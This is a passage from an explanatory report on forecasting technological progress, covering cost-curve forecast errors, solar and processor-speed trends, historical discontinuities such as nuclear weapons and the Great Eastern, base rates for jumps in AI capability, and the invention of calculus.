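Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected costs and output for 62 technologies, which they grouped as chemicals, computer hardware, energy and other products. The records covered 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they picked a past year, fitted a law using only the data available by then, and predicted the cost in every later year. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process.

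They tried six laws this way. One, which combined time and cumulative output, matched past data well but made such large and erratic forecasting errors that they removed it from the comparison. The other five gave 37,745 errors to analyse. Based on middle values from their results, the typical error grew roughly as follows.

| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast wrong by a factor of | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

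Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Accuracy varied far more from one technology to another than from one law to another. The two laws gave similar forecasts because, as Nagy and colleagues show, cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, which covers 28 areas of technology, favours Moore's law where the data mix many designs and Wright's law for a single design in one factory.

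The percentage by which costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production, which Wright's law treats as constant, can change. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve* (2015) found that it had increased for five of eight energy-related technologies, including compact fluorescent lamps and installed solar panels, and linked the increases partly to government programmes that promoted the technologies' use. Extending the earlier trends for these five would have overestimated their later costs.

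### Why the slope causes most of the error

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) looked for a way to estimate in advance how large a forecast's error was likely to be. They started with 66 products and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. More than half of the remaining 53 were industrial chemicals. The rest included computer hardware, energy sources, household goods, food and DNA sequencing.

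Their model treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative for a product that is getting cheaper. The shocks are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so the effect of a shock is permanent. In the more common model, costs scatter around a fixed line and a shock has no lasting effect. A forecaster who accepts the random walk should therefore extend the trend from the latest cost, even if that cost is well off the fitted line. Farmer and Lafond found that this gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

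Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The forecast has two sources of error:

- τ new shocks will accumulate. Each has a variance of σ², so together they contribute σ²τ.
- The estimated slope is an average of m noisy changes, so it has a variance of σ²/m. Extending the line for τ years multiplies the slope's error by τ and its variance by τ², which contributes σ²τ²/m.

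Adding the two gives

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

When a forecaster estimates the slope from five yearly changes (m = 5) and forecasts 20 years ahead (τ = 20), the shocks contribute 20σ² to the variance of the forecast error. Uncertainty about the slope contributes 400σ²/5, or 80σ², which is four-fifths of the total. The total is 100σ², so the typical error (one standard deviation) is 10σ. If the forecaster knew the slope exactly, the typical error would be only 4.5σ. With 20 yearly changes instead of five, the two sources contribute equally and the typical error is 6.3σ.

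The table applies the formula to four of the products. It gives the typical error as a factor, so 2.0 means the true cost could easily be twice or half the forecast.

| Product | Yearly fall in cost | σ | Total fall in 20 years | Error if slope is known | Error with m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | 1.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| PVC plastic | 7% | 0.06 | 4-fold | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 7-fold | 2.0 | 4.5 |
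| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 22,000-fold | 2.9 | 11 |

Across the data set, products that improved faster also had noisier costs, which Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect. But an 11-fold error is small compared with a 22,000-fold fall, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about the price of a transistor and still be right that computing would become extremely cheap.

### How the formula compared with real errors

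Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using five yearly changes and extending up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted value, so the typical error was about 1.4 times as large as predicted on a logarithmic scale.

They attributed the difference to momentum, meaning that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. They added a single number for the strength of this effect and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. That value fit well for forecasts at nearly every distance from 1 to 20 years ahead, which is some evidence for the explanation. However, when they estimated momentum directly from the individual products, the average was only about 0.25.

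The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many of them overlap. Only nine of the 53 products had records long enough to test a 20-year forecast, and US milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of all forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that the overall pattern still held when they weighted every product equally, and when they dropped half of the products at random.

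Their results also bear on how much history to use. Errors shrank as they lengthened the record from four yearly changes to 16. If products had often moved to a new rate of progress and stayed there, the older data would have been misleading and short records would have done better. Most apparent changes of pace in these products were therefore probably noise. (AI time horizons have behaved differently so far, because the faster recent pace continued.)

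Some of the cost records contain breaks in trend. Farmer and Lafond left them in, so the measured errors include the effects of the breaks. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. Over long periods, progress was slightly slower than the forecasts, but for forecasts up to 11 years ahead they could not distinguish this difference from chance.

### Solar power, a trend that experts underrated

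In 1956 a solar module cost $256 per watt of capacity, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost $0.82. But costs rose in the years before 2009, partly because materials had become more expensive, and a forecaster who looked only at those years would have thought the decline was over.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

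| Assumed yearly fall | Cost in 2020, if $100 in 2010 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | $77 |
| 6% (faster than every projection) | $54 |
| 10% (roughly the long-run trend) | $35 |
| 15% (actual) | $20 |

Extending the long-run trend would also have overestimated the cost, but by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.9 for the average projection.

Modellers call these figures projections, not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions about policy. But policy does not explain the whole gap, since the projected costs were too high even in scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest innovation. Way and colleagues note that many of the teams already used Wright's law but had added limits to it, such as a minimum cost and a maximum speed at which solar power could spread. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums. The modellers had assumed that costs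 would level off, and they greatly underestimated how far costs could fall first.

Later studies made similar mistakes. *The future arrived early* (pv magazine, 2025), by researchers who had reviewed 40 studies and 150 scenarios, reports that most of the studies expected large solar plants to cost between $160 and $630 per kilowatt in 2050. The global average was already about $500, so the highest estimates had proved too high, though the lower ones may still be right. According to the researchers, costs had fallen by a fairly stable percentage with each doubling of output, but forecasters had often assumed too few doublings.

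Experts have also underestimated costs, and Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Mechanical extrapolation has the advantage that anyone can measure its past errors and use them to set a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond applied their method to 33 yearly changes in solar module prices and estimated a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their middle estimate for 2030 works out at about $0.15 per watt, with roughly a two-in-three chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42.

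A long fall in the cost of one technology does not guarantee a similar fall for related technologies. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, forecast the components of solar and wind costs separately and concluded that solar power would probably keep getting cheaper, but wind power might soon reach its minimum cost.

### Processor speed, a trend that stopped

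For about three decades, chip makers could shrink transistors and run them faster without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues explained how in 1974, and the relationship they described is called Dennard scaling. If a transistor becomes 30% shorter and narrower, twice as many fit in the same area. If designers also cut the voltage by 30% and raise the switching speed by about 40%, each transistor uses half as much power, so the chip gives off the same total heat.

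Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. Dennard scaling broke down around 2005 because voltage could not be lowered much below one volt without transistors leaking too much current even when switched off. If the voltage stays the same, shrinking transistors and speeding them up as described above leaves the power each one uses unchanged, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat. Designers stopped raising speeds at the old pace and put several processors on each chip instead.

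Extending the 1993–2004 trend in processor speed by 20 years gives about 3,900 gigahertz in 2024. Intel's fastest desktop processor that year reached 6.2 gigahertz, so the forecast would have been more than 600 times too high. The typical 20-year error for transistor costs in the earlier table is a factor of 11. Past speeds gave little sign of the coming limit, but engineers who followed voltage and heat could see it approaching.

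The number of transistors on a chip, a closely related measure, kept growing. Intel's 3.8-gigahertz chip had 125 million transistors. Apple's M1, released in 2020 and about the same size, had 16 billion, a doubling about every 28 months. Someone forecasting "computer progress" in 2004 would have been roughly right if they had extended the trend in transistor counts, but wildly wrong if they had extended the trend in clock speed.

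### Forecasting how far a technology will spread

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of testing from costs to adoption, using data on the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Nearly the same slightly lopsided S-curve fitted all of them. The study's forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the true level of adoption, even decades ahead and even when the technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level.

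The first part of an S-curve is almost no guide to its ceiling, as noted earlier, but these forecasts work better than a simple curve fit because they use information from other technologies, including the shape of the curve and the usual range of growth rates. The test was also easier than real forecasting in some ways. The data include only technologies that had completed at least 80% of their growth, according to *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), a thesis that contains an earlier version of the study. Only 68 of the 120 technologies had enough early data for a forecast at the 5% stage. "Typically" refers to the median error, so up to half of the forecasts could have missed by more than a factor of two.

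Forecasts remain very uncertain while a technology is still growing almost exponentially. Wagenvoort and colleagues give a 90% range for solar power in 2050 of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold spread. The world generated about 31 petawatt-hours of electricity from all sources in 2024. The thesis estimated that solar power could be from 0.3% to 14% of the way to its ceiling.

Wagenvoort also found that the standard ways of fitting an S-curve tend to put the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even after 30% of the curve is visible. Forecasters who use them will therefore tend to predict a plateau too soon.

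### What the data leave out

These tests include only technologies that lasted long enough to measure. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and output, so a product that failed after three years could not qualify. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 products for not improving, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They based this decision on each product's full record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had.

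The tests excluded technologies whose costs were not already falling, and these may be the norm. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after adjusting for inflation. Carbon capture, for example, became no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. The tests therefore show how far an established decline in cost is likely to continue, but not how likely a new technology is to begin one.

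Most of the data are also about cost, and a technology can become much cheaper without doing anything new. INET Oxford, the economics institute where several of these researchers work, has announced a programme to study how AI's capabilities improve and how quickly AI spreads.

A technology that nobody has invented yet has no cost record to extend. In 1940, a forecaster with perfect data on every existing source of electricity could not have included the silicon solar cell in a forecast, because Bell Labs only introduced it in 1954.

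The cost records also leave out replacement, because each follows a single product and does not show what its users switched to. If both products already exist, a forecaster can compare their trends. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar modules that cost a third as much in 2013 and never got cheaper. With solar costs falling by about 10% a year, solar would be expected to match the rival's cost after about 11 years, in 2024, and the error formula gives the probability of an earlier or later date. A forecaster cannot do this calculation for a successor that has not yet been built, so the measured errors do not include the risk that one will suddenly make the old trend irrelevant.

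## How often technologies have jumped, and what caused the jumps

Researchers at AI Impacts searched history to find out how often advances land far above the earlier trend. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the brightness of lamps. They found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

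### How to count a jump in years

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. Many came from friends and readers, some of whom hoped to win a reward the group had offered, and the researchers found others by searching online for abrupt-looking graphs. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how they turned suggestions into metrics. If someone told them that fishing hooks had become much stronger in 1997, they would look for records of the hooks' strength, their cost, and how many fish a hook could catch. They chose metrics mostly by which records they could find, and left out those that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They never finished examining around fifty of the suggestions.

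For each new record, they compared the gain with the earlier rate of progress:

discontinuity = gain ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

Suppose a metric that had been rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the time elapsed, a jump equal to a century of progress counts as zero if it follows a century without any.

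The researchers treated nearly all trends as linear or exponential, judging by eye, and the choice affects the calculated size of a discontinuity. If the metric in the example had been growing by 1% a year, the rise from 600 to 800 would have taken about 29 years, and the discontinuity would be 24 years.

AI Impacts called a discontinuity "large" if it was equivalent to at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and "moderate" if it was equivalent to between 10 and 100. They called it "robust" if one of their researchers judged that the new point clearly departed from a well-established trend. When the earlier points are few or scattered, a new one can be far from the best-fit line without being surprising. For example, Christopher Columbus's second voyage to America counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, mainly because his first voyage was so slow. AI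 Impacts attributes the difference to chance, the crew's experience and the fact that Columbus was trying to reach America only on the second voyage.

### Ten clear jumps in 38 trends

The researchers counted 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, of which 39 were large. They judged only 14 of the large ones robust. Those 14 came from the ten events below, since one event can cause a jump in several trends.

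| Event | Year | Metric | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BCE | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 |
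| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| R-7 missile | 1957 | Crossing speed of a weapon | about 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. On average, these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in a trend, or 38% in the trends that had any. They made up 1.4% of new records, and the average trend had about one every thousand years.

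A long discontinuity can mean that the advance was enormous or that earlier progress was very slow. The Eiffel Tower was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder, yet it counts as a jump of about 10,000 years in the trend for the tallest structure ever built, because that record had barely moved since the pyramids. Nuclear weapons improved on earlier explosives more than 2,000-fold and count as 7,000 years. (The researchers did not judge the Eiffel Tower's jump robust.)

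Jumps often came with a change of rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of rate, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though not always a robust one. Katja Grace infers that someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress to follow, but says this was a quick observation that needs checking.

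The way the researchers measured jumps explains part of this overlap. The air speed record rose by 16 miles an hour per year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards. Two years at the new pace add 258 miles an hour, which is 16 years of progress at the old pace. The formula would give a 14-year discontinuity even if speed had climbed steadily over those two years. So some of the smaller discontinuities are probably changes of rate that look like jumps because the records are widely spaced.

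### Famous inventions that did not jump

Penicillin did not cause even a ten-year discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. Deaths fell quickly around the time it arrived, but the steepest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. An earlier drug seems to have worked about as well in patients who took it, although taking it was dreadful.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker. But the records are poor, and two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like much bigger advances. American cotton production grew as fast before Whitney's machine as after it.

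AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier results in its image-recognition contest, and those results covered just two years, hardly enough to establish a trend. The best chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. The printing press also produced no robust jump in the number of books, but growth sped up afterward, with output doubling every 43 years instead of every 104.

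### Nuclear weapons and a new source of energy

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from around 0.5 to around 2, or one doubling every 500 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had a rating of about 4,500. At the earlier rate, the roughly 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using more exact data, puts the figure at about 7,000 years.

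Nuclear bombs brought a jump in explosive power because splitting a nucleus releases vastly more energy than any chemical reaction between atoms. The threshold at which a chain reaction starts to grow determines only whether a bomb explodes.

Physicists knew about this energy long before they knew how to release it. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed 25 years of work on transforming atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report of the meeting in the journal *Nature*, includes his warning that hopes of getting power from such transformations were "the merest moonshine". The report also describes the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, as likely to become a very powerful research tool.

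The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. Soon afterwards, as he crossed a street, he realised that if an atom hit by one neutron gave off two, a large enough mass of such atoms would sustain a chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013) dates the idea to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke, though Szilard was later unsure even of the month.

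Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. He suspected beryllium, because published figures for the mass of helium were wrong and made beryllium look unstable. The reactions in his 1934 patent application would not have worked either. He still took the idea seriously enough to assign the patent to the British navy to keep it secret, but he could not interest other physicists.

The missing piece for a nuclear chain reaction came in late 1938, when chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Many experts still had doubts. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that Enrico Fermi first responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" and, when pressed, gave it a 10% chance. Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction in December 1942.

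A forecaster in 1933 could therefore have worked out roughly how much energy a nuclear explosive would release, but not whether anyone could build one, or when. The history of explosives would not have helped answer any of these questions. Rutherford's judgment was reasonable given the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released, but he mistook the limits of those methods for limits on the whole field.

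The late discovery also made the jump more abrupt. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that by the time physicists realised a bomb was feasible, building one was already worth an enormous sum. The United States went almost straight to a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. If physicists had understood fission in 1900, governments might have spent decades on smaller efforts first.

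### Flight, missiles and the range threshold

Until 1919, the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. The record for passenger liners had been rising by about 0.22 knots a year and stood at around 26 knots. In June 1919 the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots. At the liners' rate of progress, gaining the extra 80 knots would have taken about 360 years. Ten years had passed since the last record, so the discontinuity was 351 years.

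Aeroplanes had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 could reach about 26 knots. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a jump. Over the next 16 years, aeroplanes gained roughly 5 knots a year, but none could fly the 1,600 or so miles across the ocean without landing. The first nonstop crossing added all those gains to the transatlantic speed record at once.

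When a faster-improving method competes from the beginning, as in the earlier example, the level does not jump. A jump occurs if something keeps the new method from competing until after it has overtaken the old one, and a longer delay makes the jump bigger.

The speed of long-range weapons also jumped in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates the R-7's speed at about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead of the trend set by ships and aircraft.

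In this case physics made a large jump unavoidable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with horizontal speed u travels a distance of

2u²/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 km, which requires a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. For the discontinuity to be under 100 years, the missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have fallen into the sea within 300 km.

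Grace points out that someone following rockets as well as aircraft could have forecast this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster and the speed needed to cross an ocean was easy to calculate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*, American air force leaders of the 1940s saw the missile's potential but expected it to supplement bombers, not replace them. They had reason to prefer that conclusion, since they saw the missile as a challenge to the manned bomber.

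### A limit that theory seemed to set

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, was mercury, which has to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (K), or about −269°C. Over the next 75 years, physicists found materials that raised the record temperature by 0.41 K a year. After 1957 they had a successful theory of superconductivity, and most of them thought it ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K.

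In 1986 two researchers who had given up on the usual metal alloys found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 K. The following year, a related ceramic, YBCO, superconducted at 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts this as a discontinuity of 140 years, because the extra 58 K would have taken about that long at the earlier rate of 0.41 K a year. Progress stayed fast afterwards, averaging 5.7 K a year.

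The 1986 discovery surprised theorists more than it surprised people following the temperature record, which rose only modestly. But the discovery showed that the supposed limit did not apply to a whole class of materials that few people had tried. Anyone who understood this had about a year's warning that the record might soon rise much further.

### One ship and four sizes of jump

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. Complete records of the largest ships don't exist, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the biggest Royal Navy ships, which were almost as large as the biggest civilian ships of the time. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity.

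But naval tonnage had been growing faster than exponentially. The researchers found that 1/tonnage³ fell in a nearly straight line, much as the reciprocal of world population did. The line reaches zero in about 1869, which would mean infinitely large ships. Since the Great Eastern appeared 11 years before that date, it could not have been more than 11 years ahead of this trend, however big Brunel had made it. Measured by weight instead of tonnage, the ship was 407 years ahead of the exponential trend and 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

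The result also depends on the starting date. From 1804 to 1852, the tonnage of the largest naval ship rose from 2,530 to 3,759, or 0.8% a year. At that rate, naval ships would have reached 22,990 tons about 210 years after the Great Eastern did. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere used a simpler method, counting how long it took for someone to build a longer ship.

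| Method | Years ahead |
|---|---|
| Exponential trend in naval tonnage | 416 |
| Exponential trend, 1804–1852 only | about 210 |
| Time until a longer ship appeared | 41 |
| Hyperbolic trend in naval tonnage | 11 |

The hyperbola fits the earlier ships best but was a terrible forecast, because it predicted infinitely large ships in 1869. The last method avoids choosing a curve, but nobody could have used it until 1899.

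The Great Eastern beat the trend in ship size by centuries. Its iron hull allowed it to be much longer than a wooden ship, but its size also reflected Brunel's ambition and poor business judgment. Its first American venture took in $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000. It never filled its cargo holds, and its owners eventually sold it for laying cables, including the second transatlantic telegraph cable in the table above. Unlike YBCO, it did not begin a period of faster progress.

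### A less selective survey

AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so its 32% doesn't measure how common jumps are in general. Sempere, in *a prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when choosing what to include. After reading briefly about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none.

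Sempere rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. To compare this with the other study, Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would prove large and robust under closer investigation, which would leave four, or 8%.

A researcher from the AI Impacts project partly checked this guess in the comments. The project had already investigated seven of the 12 technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly had a big discontinuity, and had confirmed large, robust jumps in three. If the same share held for all 12, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have had such a jump. Seven cases are too few to establish that rate, and they may not be typical of the 12.

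Sempere's sample is better, but the measurements are weaker. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, credits aviation with a big discontinuity because the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anyone before them. This judgment about the inventors may be true, but it doesn't measure how far their aeroplane was ahead of a trend. Sempere also acknowledges that someone interested in discontinuities may be too ready to see them.

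### Reasons to doubt the counts

The way AI Impacts selected its trends almost certainly makes jumps look too common, so its researchers describe the 32% as something like an upper bound. They may also have missed some jumps because they studied some trends for only part of their history, but this bias is smaller.

Incomplete old records are a bigger problem for the size of individual jumps. If a historian found one forgotten cotton gin from the 1760s, a discontinuity of more than a thousand years could shrink to almost nothing. The robustness test removes most such cases, but it depends on a researcher's opinion of what counts as a clear trend. It eliminated 25 of the 39 large discontinuities. Grace would not be surprised if more work changed one or two of the ten events on the list, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

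The choice of metrics matters more when applying the results to AI. The researchers divided their trends by what each one measured. A "product feature" is a desirable quality that isn't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A "performance" metric comes close to measuring that purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day.

| Type of metric | Trends | Share with a large discontinuity |
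|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 69% |
| Technical feature | 8 | 38% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0% |
| Other | 8 | 13% |

These figures include discontinuities that were not robust, and six performance trends is a small sample. Still, the pattern fits the argument that investment smooths progress. The Paris Gun shows what can happen in a metric that few people are trying to improve. Its shells reached an altitude of 25 miles, when the previous record was about one mile, but the Germans built it in the First World War to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. They accepted a small shell, poor accuracy and a barrel that wore out quickly. Other armies might have built such a gun earlier if they had seen a use for it.

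Transatlantic speed records are weak evidence for the same idea. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and their records improved in small steps. Airlines and air forces later paid less attention to the transatlantic record, and it rose in larger steps.

Nuclear weapons did not clearly jump in cost-effectiveness either. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost roughly $17,000 to build for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure covers only the explosive, while the others cover a whole bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests the same explanation, since people care more about cost-effectiveness than about explosive power per kilogram. But a commander in 1945 also cared how much one aircraft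 could destroy, and that did jump when a single aircraft became able to destroy a city.

### A base rate for AI

Both studies put the chance of a large, robust jump at about 0.1% per year for a typical technology or trend. This rate does not transfer well to AI, because it counts only jumps worth a century of earlier progress, and AI has been improving too quickly for that to be a sensible test. When METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months, ten years of progress would have meant 17 doublings, so an AI system that jumped from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person 70 years would barely have counted as a moderate discontinuity. A century of progress would have meant 171 doublings, a factor of more than 10⁵¹.

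Many of the ten listed advances were much smaller than their size in years of progress suggests. The pyramid, the Great Eastern, the George Washington Bridge, the transatlantic flight and YBCO beat the previous records by factors of about two to six. A fourfold jump in time horizon would have equaled 14 months of progress at the seven-month doubling time, and only about seven months at the faster pace METR reported in November 2026. Neither study would have recorded such a jump, though it would have mattered a great deal to anyone planning safety tests.

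A sudden investment would also have to be very large to cause a discontinuity. A reader commenting on *a prior for technological discontinuities* considered a secret $1 trillion AI project at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. Spending on the biggest models was growing so fast that this project, though 10,000 times larger, would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

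The chance that a technology will have a clear jump at some point in its history is easier to apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on how many years the technology takes to develop. Sempere's 8% to 24% is the best available range, and about 10% is a reasonable starting point for a single broad measure of AI, chosen in advance. The 32% from the more selective study is closer to an upper limit. If most of AI's development happens in a few decades, that 10% chance would fall within those decades, so the yearly chance would be several times the historical 0.1%.

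A jump in at least one important ability is more likely than a jump in any particular one. If ten abilities each had an independent 10% chance of jumping, the chance of at least one jump would be about 65%. Abilities that come from the same models are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. A reader of Sempere's survey made the good point that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter, even if the standard metrics stayed on trend.

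The estimate may also need adjusting for AI itself. Neither of the two AI trends that AI Impacts examined, chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of even ten years, but chess is one narrow skill and the image recognition trend covers only three years. In 2020, Sempere instead raised the estimate for AI from about 10% to 30%, partly because the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. Another forecaster replied that GPT-3 had followed a known relationship between a model's size and its performance. Sempere called the adjustment unprincipled and expected to revise it after more thought. Sempere also said that historical rates might apply only while humans do the research.

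## The invention of calculus as a historical test case

The surveys of technological jumps relied on records such as ship sizes and air speeds. Mathematics has no such record, so we have to judge whether calculus was a jump by comparing what mathematicians could do before and after it. Many of its results were older than the method. The clearest change was that mathematicians could solve new problems faster once Leibniz had published general rules in 1684.

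### What mathematicians already knew

Around 225 BC Archimedes found the area of a segment of a parabola by filling it with triangles. MacTutor's *A history of the calculus* describes this as the first known sum of an infinite series, and says that no further progress followed until the sixteenth century. This overlooks the Kerala school in southern India. Its founder, Madhava, and his successors wrote sines, cosines and other trigonometric quantities as infinite series more than two centuries before Newton. One of their results was

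π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …

Leibniz found the same series in Paris in 1673.

By then, European mathematicians had worked on areas and tangents for decades:

- Bonaventura Cavalieri treated an area as a collection of infinitely many lines. He found the areas under y = x² and several higher powers, then guessed the general rule from the pattern.
- Pierre de Fermat found the highest and lowest points of curves by looking for places where the tangent is level.
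- John Wallis extended the pattern for areas to fractional powers in 1656.
- James Gregory and Isaac Barrow published geometrical proofs, in 1668 and 1670, that finding a tangent and finding an area are inverse problems. This is now the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Historians disagree about how much Barrow understood. MacTutor says he was working towards the fundamental theorem of calculus but never stated it explicitly. *Barrow and Leibniz on the fundamental theorem of the calculus* (2011) goes through his proof line by line and finds it rigorous even by modern standards. It also quotes a historian who thought the result was not fundamental to Barrow, so he may have proved the theorem without seeing what it could be used for.

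### One area, three methods

The area under the parabola y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1 shows what the new method changed.

Archimedes' approach starts with the bowl-shaped segment that the line y = 1 cuts off from the parabola y = x², between x = −1 and x = 1. The largest triangle that fits inside has an area of 1. Two smaller triangles in the remaining gaps together add 1/4, four more add 1/16, and so on, for a total of 4/3. A rectangle around the segment has an area of 2, which leaves 2/3 under the curve. Half of that, 1/3, lies between 0 and 1.

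Gilles de Roberval, a contemporary of Fermat, used thin strips. With n strips, each has a width of 1/n, and their heights are 0, (1/n)², (2/n)² and so on. Their total area is

(0² + 1² + 2² + … + (n − 1)²)/n³

A known formula for the sum of squares turns this into 1/3 − 1/(2n) + 1/(6n²). The total is 0.285 with ten strips and 0.328 with a hundred, and it approaches 1/3 as n grows.

The new method uses the rate at which the area grows. Let A be the area from 0 to x. Moving the right-hand edge a tiny distance h adds a strip about x² high and h wide, so A grows at a rate of x². In other words, the derivative of A is x². The rules for derivatives give 3x² for x³, so A is x³/3, which is 1/3 at x = 1.

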